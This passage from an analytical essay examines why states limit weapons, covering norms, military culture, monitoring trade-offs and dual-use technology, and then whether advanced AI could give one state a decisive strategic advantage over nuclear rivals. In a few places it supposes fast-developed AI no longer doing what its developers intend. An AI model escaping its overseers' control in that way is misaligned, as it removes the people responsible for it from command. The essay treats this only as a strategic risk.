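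Tannenwald explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons, but the country built thousands of them in the same years, which matters more for premise 1. Biological weapons show a similar gap between use and possession. Britain and the United States started their programmes during the Second World War because they feared German and Japanese ones, despite the old norm against poison and disease. McCauley and Payne argue that the present ban has also weakened into a taboo on use, because states could not agree on how to verify limits on what they hold. Norms seem much better at supporting rules on use than at making states give up weapons they want.

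### Military culture in the Second World War

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) examines three kinds of warfare that governments had hoped to restrain, namely submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. For each, Legro asked which of three factors best predicted the conduct of the main powers, above all Britain and Germany: the strength of the international rule, the military advantage from breaking it, or the culture of the armed service concerned, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight.

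Military culture explains these decisions better than the other factors do. Of the rules on submarines, bombing and gas, the submarine rule was the clearest, but it collapsed first. The rule against gas was weaker, since neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol, yet it held between the major powers in Europe. The German navy thought of submarines as a way to attack trade, while the Royal Navy had organised itself around the battle fleet and at first restricted its submarines even where attacks on shipping would have been worthwhile. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, and no major army in Europe had made gas part of its normal way of fighting.

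Lamberth and Scharre put more weight on reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will answer in kind. They think this fear led Hitler to spare British cities at first, and that restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Unlike reciprocity, Legro's explanation covers why Britain was willing to begin bombing. British bombers had been attacking industry in the Ruhr since May 1940.

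Legro's finding modifies the utility thesis more than it refutes it. Two navies saw different uses for the same kind of vessel, so a weapon's judged value depends on the organisation judging it as well as on the weapon itself. What a weapon can do is therefore a poor guide to how useful a government will judge it.

British decisions about gas show both effects. In the summer of 1940, Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, although it had promised not to use gas first. In July 1944, as flying bombs fell on London, Churchill dismissed the moral objections to gas and asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using it would benefit Britain. They answered that gas would not be decisive and would invite retaliation, and he reluctantly dropped the idea. Culture may partly explain the military's low opinion of gas, but that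 opinion was on record before the decision. The 1940 plan suggests that a government facing defeat would have set aside the rule against first use.

### When inspections reveal too much

Norms and culture mostly explain how states fight. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom agree to limit the weapons they build, even though arming is expensive and often leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged. Fear of cheating explains this only in part, because a state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to attack.

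They set this out in a model with two states. One could arm in secret. The other watches, and can respond by arming too or going to war. In a deal, the first state promises not to arm and the second makes concessions in return. The promise is credible if the expected loss from being caught is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded, and S is the most the other side can offer for compliance. G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the next period relative to the present one.

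This invented example ignores discounting and sets λ to 0.1, S to 20 and k to 1. If the weapon is worth 100 to the cheater, monitoring has to catch about 39 percent of unfinished efforts to deter cheating. If it is worth 200, the share rises to about 94 percent. If it is worth less than 10, the cheater would lose more than it gains even without monitoring, so none is needed.

Judged value is part of this theory because it determines G. A state will not build a weapon that it thinks is worth less than its cost, with or without a treaty, which was roughly the American position on biological weapons in 1969. The more decisive a weapon seems, the closer monitoring must come to perfection. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter much less when the other side still has a hundred. States would therefore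 renounce marginal weapons and only cap decisive ones, as they have in the record, even if they had no special reluctance to give up decisive weapons.

A state can also safely accept only so much monitoring. As inspectors see more, the state that sent them learns more about its rival's other forces, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if enough monitoring to reassure one side is still safe for the other.

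The model implies that two sides could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, even over a decisive weapon that one of them could build quickly. A state that cheated under perfect monitoring would be no better off than one that armed openly without a deal, and keeping the agreement would save both sides the cost of competing. This contradicts premise 1, but it depends on the strong assumptions that each state knows what the other stands to gain and lose, and that a secret effort is unlikely to succeed before anyone can react. The state that gives up the weapon also has to trust that the concessions it receives in return will continue, and Ukraine's experience makes that harder.

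The historical evidence for the trade-off is good. Britain and the other naval powers limited battleships between the wars but not armies or air forces. Judged value alone would not predict this, since most naval officers thought battleships decided wars at sea. The Admiralty thought large ships did not need inspections, because nobody could hide one. It objected to inspections of other forces because they might reveal that some British stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level".

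Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors instead of proving that it had stopped. The security office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and captured recordings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. They had some reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

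The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. American officials later devised a sensor that could detect a banned missile at a missile factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. The treaty abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both sides kept other nuclear missiles, so redundancy may explain their decision to give these up just as well as better inspections do.

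### Weapons that look like civilian technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off worse. They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, counting some in more than one period, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, they assessed how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy used the technology. They then examined whether states had reached agreements and what obstacles they had faced.

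| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits with little or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel and chemicals: limits with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". A rival must inspect a system closely to tell whether it is a weapon, but close inspection reveals too much other sensitive information. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, on which the superpowers held talks three times between 1978 and 1989 without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify,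 and that cooperative measures might give away sensitive information.

Vaynman and Volpe cite this case as evidence against the view that states refuse limits because they want the military advantage. They argue that both superpowers could have gained from a ban. But the Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile and had announced a large missile defence programme in 1983. A government that wants a weapon can cite verification problems as a respectable reason to refuse limits, so officials' stated reasons need the same scrutiny here as in the 1969 review.

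The one exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as support for their theory, because the treaty has no inspections and worked badly. But their theory doesn't explain why states signed it, whereas the low military value states saw in biological weapons does. It is also hard to separate the explanations for missile limits. Coe and Vaynman think these limits became possible in the early 1970s because satellites had improved, while Vaynman and Volpe think it was mainly because military missiles had come to look different from space rockets.

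Vaynman and Volpe set aside politics and the balance of power to isolate the effect of technology, but they do not claim that technology alone explains these decisions. They expect military uses of AI to fall in the dead zone.

### Gray's paradox

The British-American strategist Colin Gray thought that all such explanations overlooked politics. His book *House of Cards* (1992) drew on the naval treaties between the wars and the American-Soviet missile talks. According to Keith Payne's summary in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control* (2020), Gray argued that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Countries arm because they are hostile to each other, and the same hostility stops them from agreeing on limits. Once they become friends, they can agree easily, but the limits no longer matter.

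In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies this to the present. He writes that the United States does not need treaties with Britain or France, while Russia and China want to overturn the international order that Washington hopes to stabilise. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that Payne co-founded, ridicules the idea that hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The paper's claim is close to premise 1, but adds that the rival is hostile.

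In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Robert Jervis gives the standard reply that enemies nearly always share some military interests, because both can lose a war that neither wanted. Thomas Schelling had likewise argued, in a Cold War essay reprinted in 2005, that a Soviet gain was not necessarily an American loss. Jervis notes that even in the Second World War, the two sides refrained from using gas. Nuclear weapons enlarged the common interest, since both superpowers needed to avoid an all-out war.

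Rivals may also sign arms control agreements for competitive reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes agreements meant to reduce arsenals, to make a surprise attack less tempting, and to gain an advantage, and notes that a single treaty can serve all three purposes for different supporters. On this view, an agreement does not prove that relations have become friendly. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's book, adds that leadership changes or domestic unrest can make agreement between adversaries possible.

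The treaties of May 1972 are a good test of Gray's paradox. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them while American forces were fighting a North Vietnamese army equipped largely by Moscow, so hostility did not make agreement impossible. Gray's supporters can answer that the treaties were unimportant. That is fair for the limit on missile launchers, which did not stop either arsenal from growing, but less fair for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both countries from building nationwide missile defences for thirty years. Trachtenberg objects that this treaty failed to achieve its purpose, because a large Soviet build-up of offensive missiles followed. But if Gray's supporters can call any agreement between enemies unimportant after the fact, his paradox is circular in the same way as a careless version of the utility thesis.

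Gray was right that politics matters a great deal. Jervis concedes that the major advances in arms control at the end of the Cold War came as the Soviet system liberalised. Hostility also raises a weapon's judged value, because an enemy's bomb is much more alarming than a friend's.

### The version of premise 1 that survives

The Soviet germ weapons programme suggests that a state may keep a weapon that it judges to have little military value. States may also give up weapons they still consider useful. Finland and Poland banned anti-personnel mines in 2012, though they probably still saw some use for them.

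The cases better support the narrower claim that governments almost never seem to renounce a weapon without a reciprocal commitment unless their leaders judge that it is not decisive. None of the cases clearly shows a government renouncing a weapon that its own leaders judged decisive while a rival remained free to keep it. Ukraine comes closest, but its leaders disagreed about the warheads' value and were under severe pressure.

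There is much less evidence about whether two rivals would both give up a weapon they judged decisive, under inspection. The Baruch Plan was the only serious attempt to abolish such a weapon, and nobody can tell from that one failure whether better monitoring would have been enough.

Judged military value is one of several factors that explain caps, and the ability to detect violations predicts the outcome at least as well. Norms, military culture and fear of retaliation all affect whether states follow rules on use, but these rules are fragile when leaders believe that breaking them will win the war or prevent defeat. Limits on developing decisive weapons are too rare to support a firm conclusion, since the test bans are the main examples.

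Premise 1 should therefore be that states very rarely renounce a weapon they judge decisive unless they can be confident that their rivals will do without it too. With that change, the argument about AI supports a forecast that the major powers will refuse a training limit if they judge the capability decisive and cannot check what their rivals are doing, but it no longer shows that they must refuse one.

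## What a decisive strategic advantage from AI would require

Premise 2 is that the major powers believe advanced AI may be decisive. The delegates in Washington in 1921 knew what a battleship was and roughly what it could do, but nobody has yet built the AI that premise 2 is about. People who call it decisive may mean anything from better drones to control of the world. The most ambitious version of the claim is that AI could give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage.

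The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He meant a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for one AI project to achieve "complete world domination". Katja Grace's guide to his chapter on the subject, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), explains that Bostrom treated the use of such an advantage as a separate question, since a project might have the power to rule the world and decline to use it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required changes over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening destruction.

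An ordinary military edge falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Drones helped Azerbaijan retake land in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but they did not let it dictate terms to Russia. A first-mover advantage, the benefit of having something before others do, may soon fade. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every older battleship look obsolete, but within two years Germany was building its own version.

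Economic leadership isn't enough either. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The country has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

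*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would also let it overturn the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States or China could lose a great deal to a rival with subnuclear dominance, including a war over Taiwan, but neither would have to submit while it could still destroy the other's cities.

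For AI to give one state a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed rivals, four conditions would have to hold:

1. The leader's AI is far more capable than anyone else's.
2. The gap lasts long enough for the leader to exploit it.
3. The leader can turn the AI's capability into military or political control.
4. The leader has a way past its rivals' secure second strike.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, list fewer requirements: a very sudden leap in military capability and a way to undermine nuclear deterrents. If the gains came gradually, they argue, other states could build their own AI and keep rough parity. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence would overpower all others. They contrast it with a "replacement doctrine",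 whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one state prevail over the rest.

### A large capability gap

Developers already use AI to help with AI research. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect a large gap to open once AI can do all of that research itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. In theory, the copies would do as much work as a million researchers. Progress might speed up much less, since researchers also need chips and time for experiments, but even a tenfold gain would fit ten years of AI development into one.

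The speed of progress determines how much a given lead is worth. Suppose that the capability of the best AI doubles every D months and that one state is L months ahead of another. Then:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/D)

If capability doubles once a year, a state with a six-month lead has AI that is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, since there is no single agreed scale for capability. For a given lead time, the ratio stays constant if the doubling time is constant, and widens only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Amadori and colleagues report a belief that once AI does its own research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. Measured as a ratio, the gap would grow only if doubling times kept shortening.

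Bostrom thought that a lead of several months might be enough to give an AI project a decisive strategic advantage. In one of his examples, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later reaches the first point in month 15, three months after the leader reached strong superintelligence.

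Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objects in a contribution to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes it enormously more productive. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity. This is a serious problem for a company but a much smaller one for a great power. A country with a quarter of the world's researchers could match all the others combined by making its own researchers three times as productive, and it might care about outpacing only one rival.

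Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that very advanced AI might overwhelm a state that has only today's systems but give no decisive advantage over a state whose AI is slightly behind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people.) The leader may need to be fifteen steps ahead instead of one. That would be hard if each step costs more than the last, because the follower's next step would then cost less than the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AI might discover more efficient ways to train its successors, which would help the leader pull away.

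A government gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it controls the AI. Developers who race through several generations of AI in a few months have little time to check whether each one still does what they want. The speed that would create a large gap between rivals therefore also makes it more likely that no government would hold the advantage.

### A gap that lasts long enough

The best-known case for a decisive lead is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year technological lead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead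 and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which was the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal only five years. He also suggests that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improved explosively. But for six months to equal the Gulf War lead, military technology would have to advance at least 40 times as fast as normal, which is a much stronger assumption than a tenfold speedup.

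The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is one example of a long lead in a decisive weapon. It lasted 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. Other gaps between the superpowers were often shorter. The first American satellite followed the first Soviet one by four months, and the first American in space followed Yuri Gagarin by less than a month. But the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb programme, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite having no bomb. The American arsenal was small, with nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948.

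Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether a more ruthless American government could have dominated the world in those years. One thought that a few bombs, quickly replaced, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Either way, the weapon that ended the war with Japan did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

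An AI lead could also disappear much faster, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop the best-equipped states. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher and use it to start its own intelligence explosion. A rival that can't steal the model may still be able to distil it by training its own model on the better one's answers.

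Stealing a model is less useful if the leader is improving quickly. If capability doubles every month, a model stolen three months ago is an eighth as capable as the leader's current one. The thief also needs enough chips to run many copies. The leader could use its AI to improve its security, though nobody knows whether AI will help defenders more than thieves. Theft is therefore a strong objection to a long lead at moderate speed, but a weaker one to a short lead at very high speed. Rivals might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

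### Turning capability into control

AI on its own cannot hold territory or sink a ship. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes it with information technologies such as radio and the internet, which have military effects only once people connect them to hardware or infrastructure. Cyberattack is the quickest way to make that connection, because it uses hardware the target already owns. Hendrycks and colleagues note that power grids and water systems often run old software that operators leave unpatched for years. An attacker who could switch huge numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes might create surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

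Another route is mass production. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics, after which robot factories could build more robot factories and produce billions of drones. A state would then have better weapons and far more of them.

People who see AI as a normal technology doubt that either route would be quick. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform manufacturing because owners had to redesign whole factories around it. Inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and organisations change slowly however good the invention is.

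Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AI advances would quickly bring military dominance, drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity changed warfare. Military strength still depends largely on having many important weapons. In Fearon's example, an AI has a brilliant idea for drone swarms, but somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces then have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller assumes that major armed forces will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely.

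War can greatly shorten these delays. Ukraine had few attack drones in early 2022 and made well over a million in 2024. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb. These cases suggest that a determined government could turn a new technology into military power in years instead of decades, but they offer little evidence that it could do so in months. Robot factories might eventually be faster, but people and existing machines would have to build the first ones.

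The enemy also reacts, as in Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets (Weisiger 2025, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*). Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so its owner has to keep replacing it. Weisiger expects AI to be most useful in cyber conflict, but observes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and did not disable the country. Military planners can also air-gap critical systems, which means keeping them physically separate from outside networks.

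Better intelligence would not remove chance from war either. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. Even if an AI had found the best possible plan, that plan could still have failed.

Even a crushing victory may not bring political control. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and that a lack of military power was not the reason. Aschenbrenner's example of the 1991 Gulf War supports this point. The coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army, but its aim was to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

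Believers in the dominance doctrine can reply that the winner would only need to stop its rivals' AI programmes, by force or by threat, so that nobody could catch up, and would not need to govern them. This is a narrower aim than building a new state in Afghanistan, but the winner would still need to know what was happening in its rivals' laboratories for years afterwards. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after its defeat.

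### Getting past a secure second strike

A state with a large, lasting and usable lead in AI would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. It would have to destroy those weapons before launch, stop the orders to launch them, or shoot them down in flight. Proponents think AI could help with all three. Missile submarines survive because they are quiet and the ocean is large, but AI might find them by combining faint signals from many sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "transparent ocean". AI might also track mobile missile launchers on land. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

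The attacker's difficulty is that almost nothing may survive. Take a rival with 200 nuclear warheads, and assume that each has the same independent chance of escaping. If an attack destroys each one with a probability of 99 percent, the chance that it destroys them all is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The chance that at least one warhead survived would be 87 percent. If missile defences then stopped nine in ten of the survivors, the chance that none got through would rise from 13 percent to about 82 percent. Combining the two methods therefore helps a great deal, which supports the proponents' case. But it leaves nearly one chance in five of a nuclear explosion in one of the attacker's cities, and real failures are not independent, since a single mistake about where the submarines are could leave dozens of warheads intact.

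Fearon thinks the attacker couldn't know these probabilities. A disarming strike would consist of thousands of uncertain steps, and no government can rehearse the whole strike against the real target. An AI could simulate it, but only by relying on assumptions that nobody could check. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the enemy's government.

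The defender can respond in many ways. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air, air-gap its command systems more strictly and choose where its launchers go by coin flip, so that no intelligence can predict their locations. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them. Against a perfect missile defence, a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance. Some of these measures would themselves be very dangerous, but they show how hard it would be for an attacker to prevent every form of retaliation.

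However, deterrent forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, the new American missile submarine. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI found new weaknesses every few months, a navy on that schedule could not keep up. This is a problem for a defence that relies on new submarines, but less so for one that relies on decoys and dispersal, which a government could arrange much sooner. The attacker would also need new hardware, unless it could attack with software alone.

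Some writers think this discussion underrates superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people who speculate about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon calls this sort of argument "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow means assuming that every defence will fail.

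People in 1900 could not have listed the weapons of 1950, so the lack of a known way to turn an AI lead into a decisive advantage proves little about the distant future. But the possibility of an unknown method is no basis for saying that a particular lead, at a particular time, would be enough. A leader deciding whether to attack would also need to be confident that the attack would work, and unfamiliar technology makes it harder to be confident.

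### A state with a six-month lead

Suppose one state has AI that can do all the work of AI research, and its rival will have the same in six months. Both have nuclear missiles on submarines and on land. To gain a decisive strategic advantage before the rival catches up, the leader would have to fit roughly the following tasks into those six months. The dates are invented.

- By the end of month two, use the AI to build far more capable AI and make sure that it still obeys.
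- Throughout, stop the rival from stealing the new models or wrecking the data centres.
- By the end of month four, design new cyber weapons, sensors and drones, make enough of them, and teach the armed forces to use them.
- By the end of month five, find a way to destroy or block practically every nuclear weapon the rival has, without a full trial.
- By the end of month six, attack or threaten to attack, force the rival to stop its AI programme, and set up some way to keep it stopped.

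People who disagree about AI expect this plan to break down at different points.

| View | First condition to fail | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress (Aschenbrenner) | Possibly none | Superhuman hacking and small numbers of new weapons are enough, even before mass production |
| Gradual progress (Christiano) | A large gap | The leader's AI is better, but not by enough to overwhelm the rival |
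| Easy copying (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | A lasting gap | The rival steals or distils the new models and catches up early |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Conversion into control | The leader has excellent designs but few finished weapons and untrained forces |
| Robust nuclear deterrence (Fearon) | A way past the second strike | The leader has better forces but cannot rule out nuclear retaliation |

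The timetable is hardest to believe where it depends on building hardware. Even if research ran ten times faster, the leader would gain only about five years of progress in weapons design and would have perhaps two months to manufacture the results. A plan based on software alone avoids this problem, but the rival is most likely to air-gap the systems most worth attacking. A lead of several years would allow more time for production and training, but Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive a much larger lead.

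A government can fear the plan without thinking it likely. If an official gave each of the four conditions an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. A defence minister may find that risk intolerable even if a forecaster considers it remote. The minister might worry even more about subnuclear dominance, which requires only the first three conditions. Fearon thinks that better targeting, for instance, could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States would survive such a defeat, so the AI would not be decisive in the sense of premise 2, but Washington would still have a strong reason not to fall behind.

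## What governments say they believe about AI's military value

Premise 2 is about belief, so it could be true even if AI never gives any state a decisive strategic advantage. American, Chinese and Russian officials have made plenty of public claims about military AI, most of them enthusiastic. But that enthusiasm may reflect any of three beliefs, and premise 2 needs the last:

- AI is useful. It helps armed forces do their existing work better or more cheaply.
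- AI gives an important edge. The side with better AI would have a real advantage in a war, but its rival could still defend itself.
- AI is decisive. The side without it would lose or have to submit.

An official's use of the word "decisive" doesn't reliably show which belief they hold. In the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, the American air and space forces promise "decisive decision advantage" over their main rivals. This seems to mean an edge from making better decisions faster than the enemy. A better test is what the official thinks would happen to a state that fell behind.

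| Statement | Main claim | Belief it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, September 2017 | The leader in AI will rule the world | Decisive |
| Chinese defence white paper, July 2019 | Intelligent warfare is coming | Important edge |
| Xi Jinping, October 2022 | China should develop intelligent combat forces faster | Useful, perhaps an important edge |
| Pentagon memorandum, January 2026 | Military AI is a race, and speed wins it | Important edge |
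| Jay Clayton, US director of national intelligence, autumn 2026 | Leading in AI matters most for national security | Important edge, close to decisive |
| Donald Trump, October 2026 | America must lead in a technology that many call bigger than the internet | Important edge, mostly economic |

### The Pentagon memorandum

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum on 9 January. The memorandum, from Secretary Pete Hegseth to commanders and senior officials, is full of orders and deadlines, which makes it better evidence of the department's views than a speech. Hegseth predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and calls the change a race.

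Hegseth orders seven projects, each under a single leader, and wants the first demonstrations within six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. A new board can waive any rule that slows this work, unless it is set by law. Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

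The "decisive variables" in the memorandum are how quickly the department adopts AI and learns from using it. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. By then many other people can use the same models, so most of the advantage he expects must come from using them better, with more computing power and with data from two decades of American operations. A government that expected one model to settle its rivalry with China would want that model before the public had it, and would probably try to stop its release.

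Hegseth never claims in the memorandum that a state with worse AI would have to submit, so the memorandum belongs with the statements that AI gives an important edge. His claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" hints at a stronger belief. In AI research, alignment means making a system do what its developers intend. If Hegseth means that, he is accepting some danger from misbehaving AI in exchange for speed. But he doesn't define the word, and he may only mean agreement between offices. He also mentions a classified annex, which may go further.

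### "Super intelligence" in the autumn of 2026

American statements became harder to interpret in the autumn, when Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* says the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. An American official who talks about super intelligence may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, not the superhuman machines Bostrom meant by the term.

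On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials meant to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members are national intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the consumer protection agency and the head of the government's personnel office. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

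Trump's own case for AI was mostly economic. After a lunch with technology executives, he called it perhaps "the biggest thing there's ever been" and praised the growth it was bringing. Clayton made the strongest security claim, that American leadership in AI is "the most important thing for national security". He was summarizing the consensus of discussions that included the heads of the leading AI companies, who would be unlikely to disagree. His claim doesn't imply that a country in second place would be defeated.

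On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). He argued that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A government can refuse limits on AI because it wants economic growth, so a refusal alone is not evidence that it thinks AI is militarily decisive.

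### What American security experts told OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an interview study in February 2026 that gives a fuller picture of American opinion. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) draw on conversations with senior figures in national security, economics and science. They thank eighteen people by name, all at American institutions. Most are former officials, including H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser. Four work at nuclear weapons laboratories, and one is OpenAI's chief economist. They do not count how many people held each view, so the study shows the range of opinions better than how common each one was.

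None of the interviewees were confident they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor, as Hegseth does. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert thought that leaders had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it.

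Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI could bring a decisive advantage, which they think depends partly on whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps as developers add computing power. They also worry that this uncertainty has created "a period of false stability", in which governments put off expensive preparations because nobody can show they are necessary. If so, governments' present calm is a poor guide to how they would behave once the evidence became clearer.

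OpenAI sells AI and would gain if governments thought AI militarily decisive, so its report that officials are unsure is fairly credible. But OpenAI also benefits from this uncertainty, because the study's proposed remedy is closer work between governments and AI companies.

### China and "intelligentized" war

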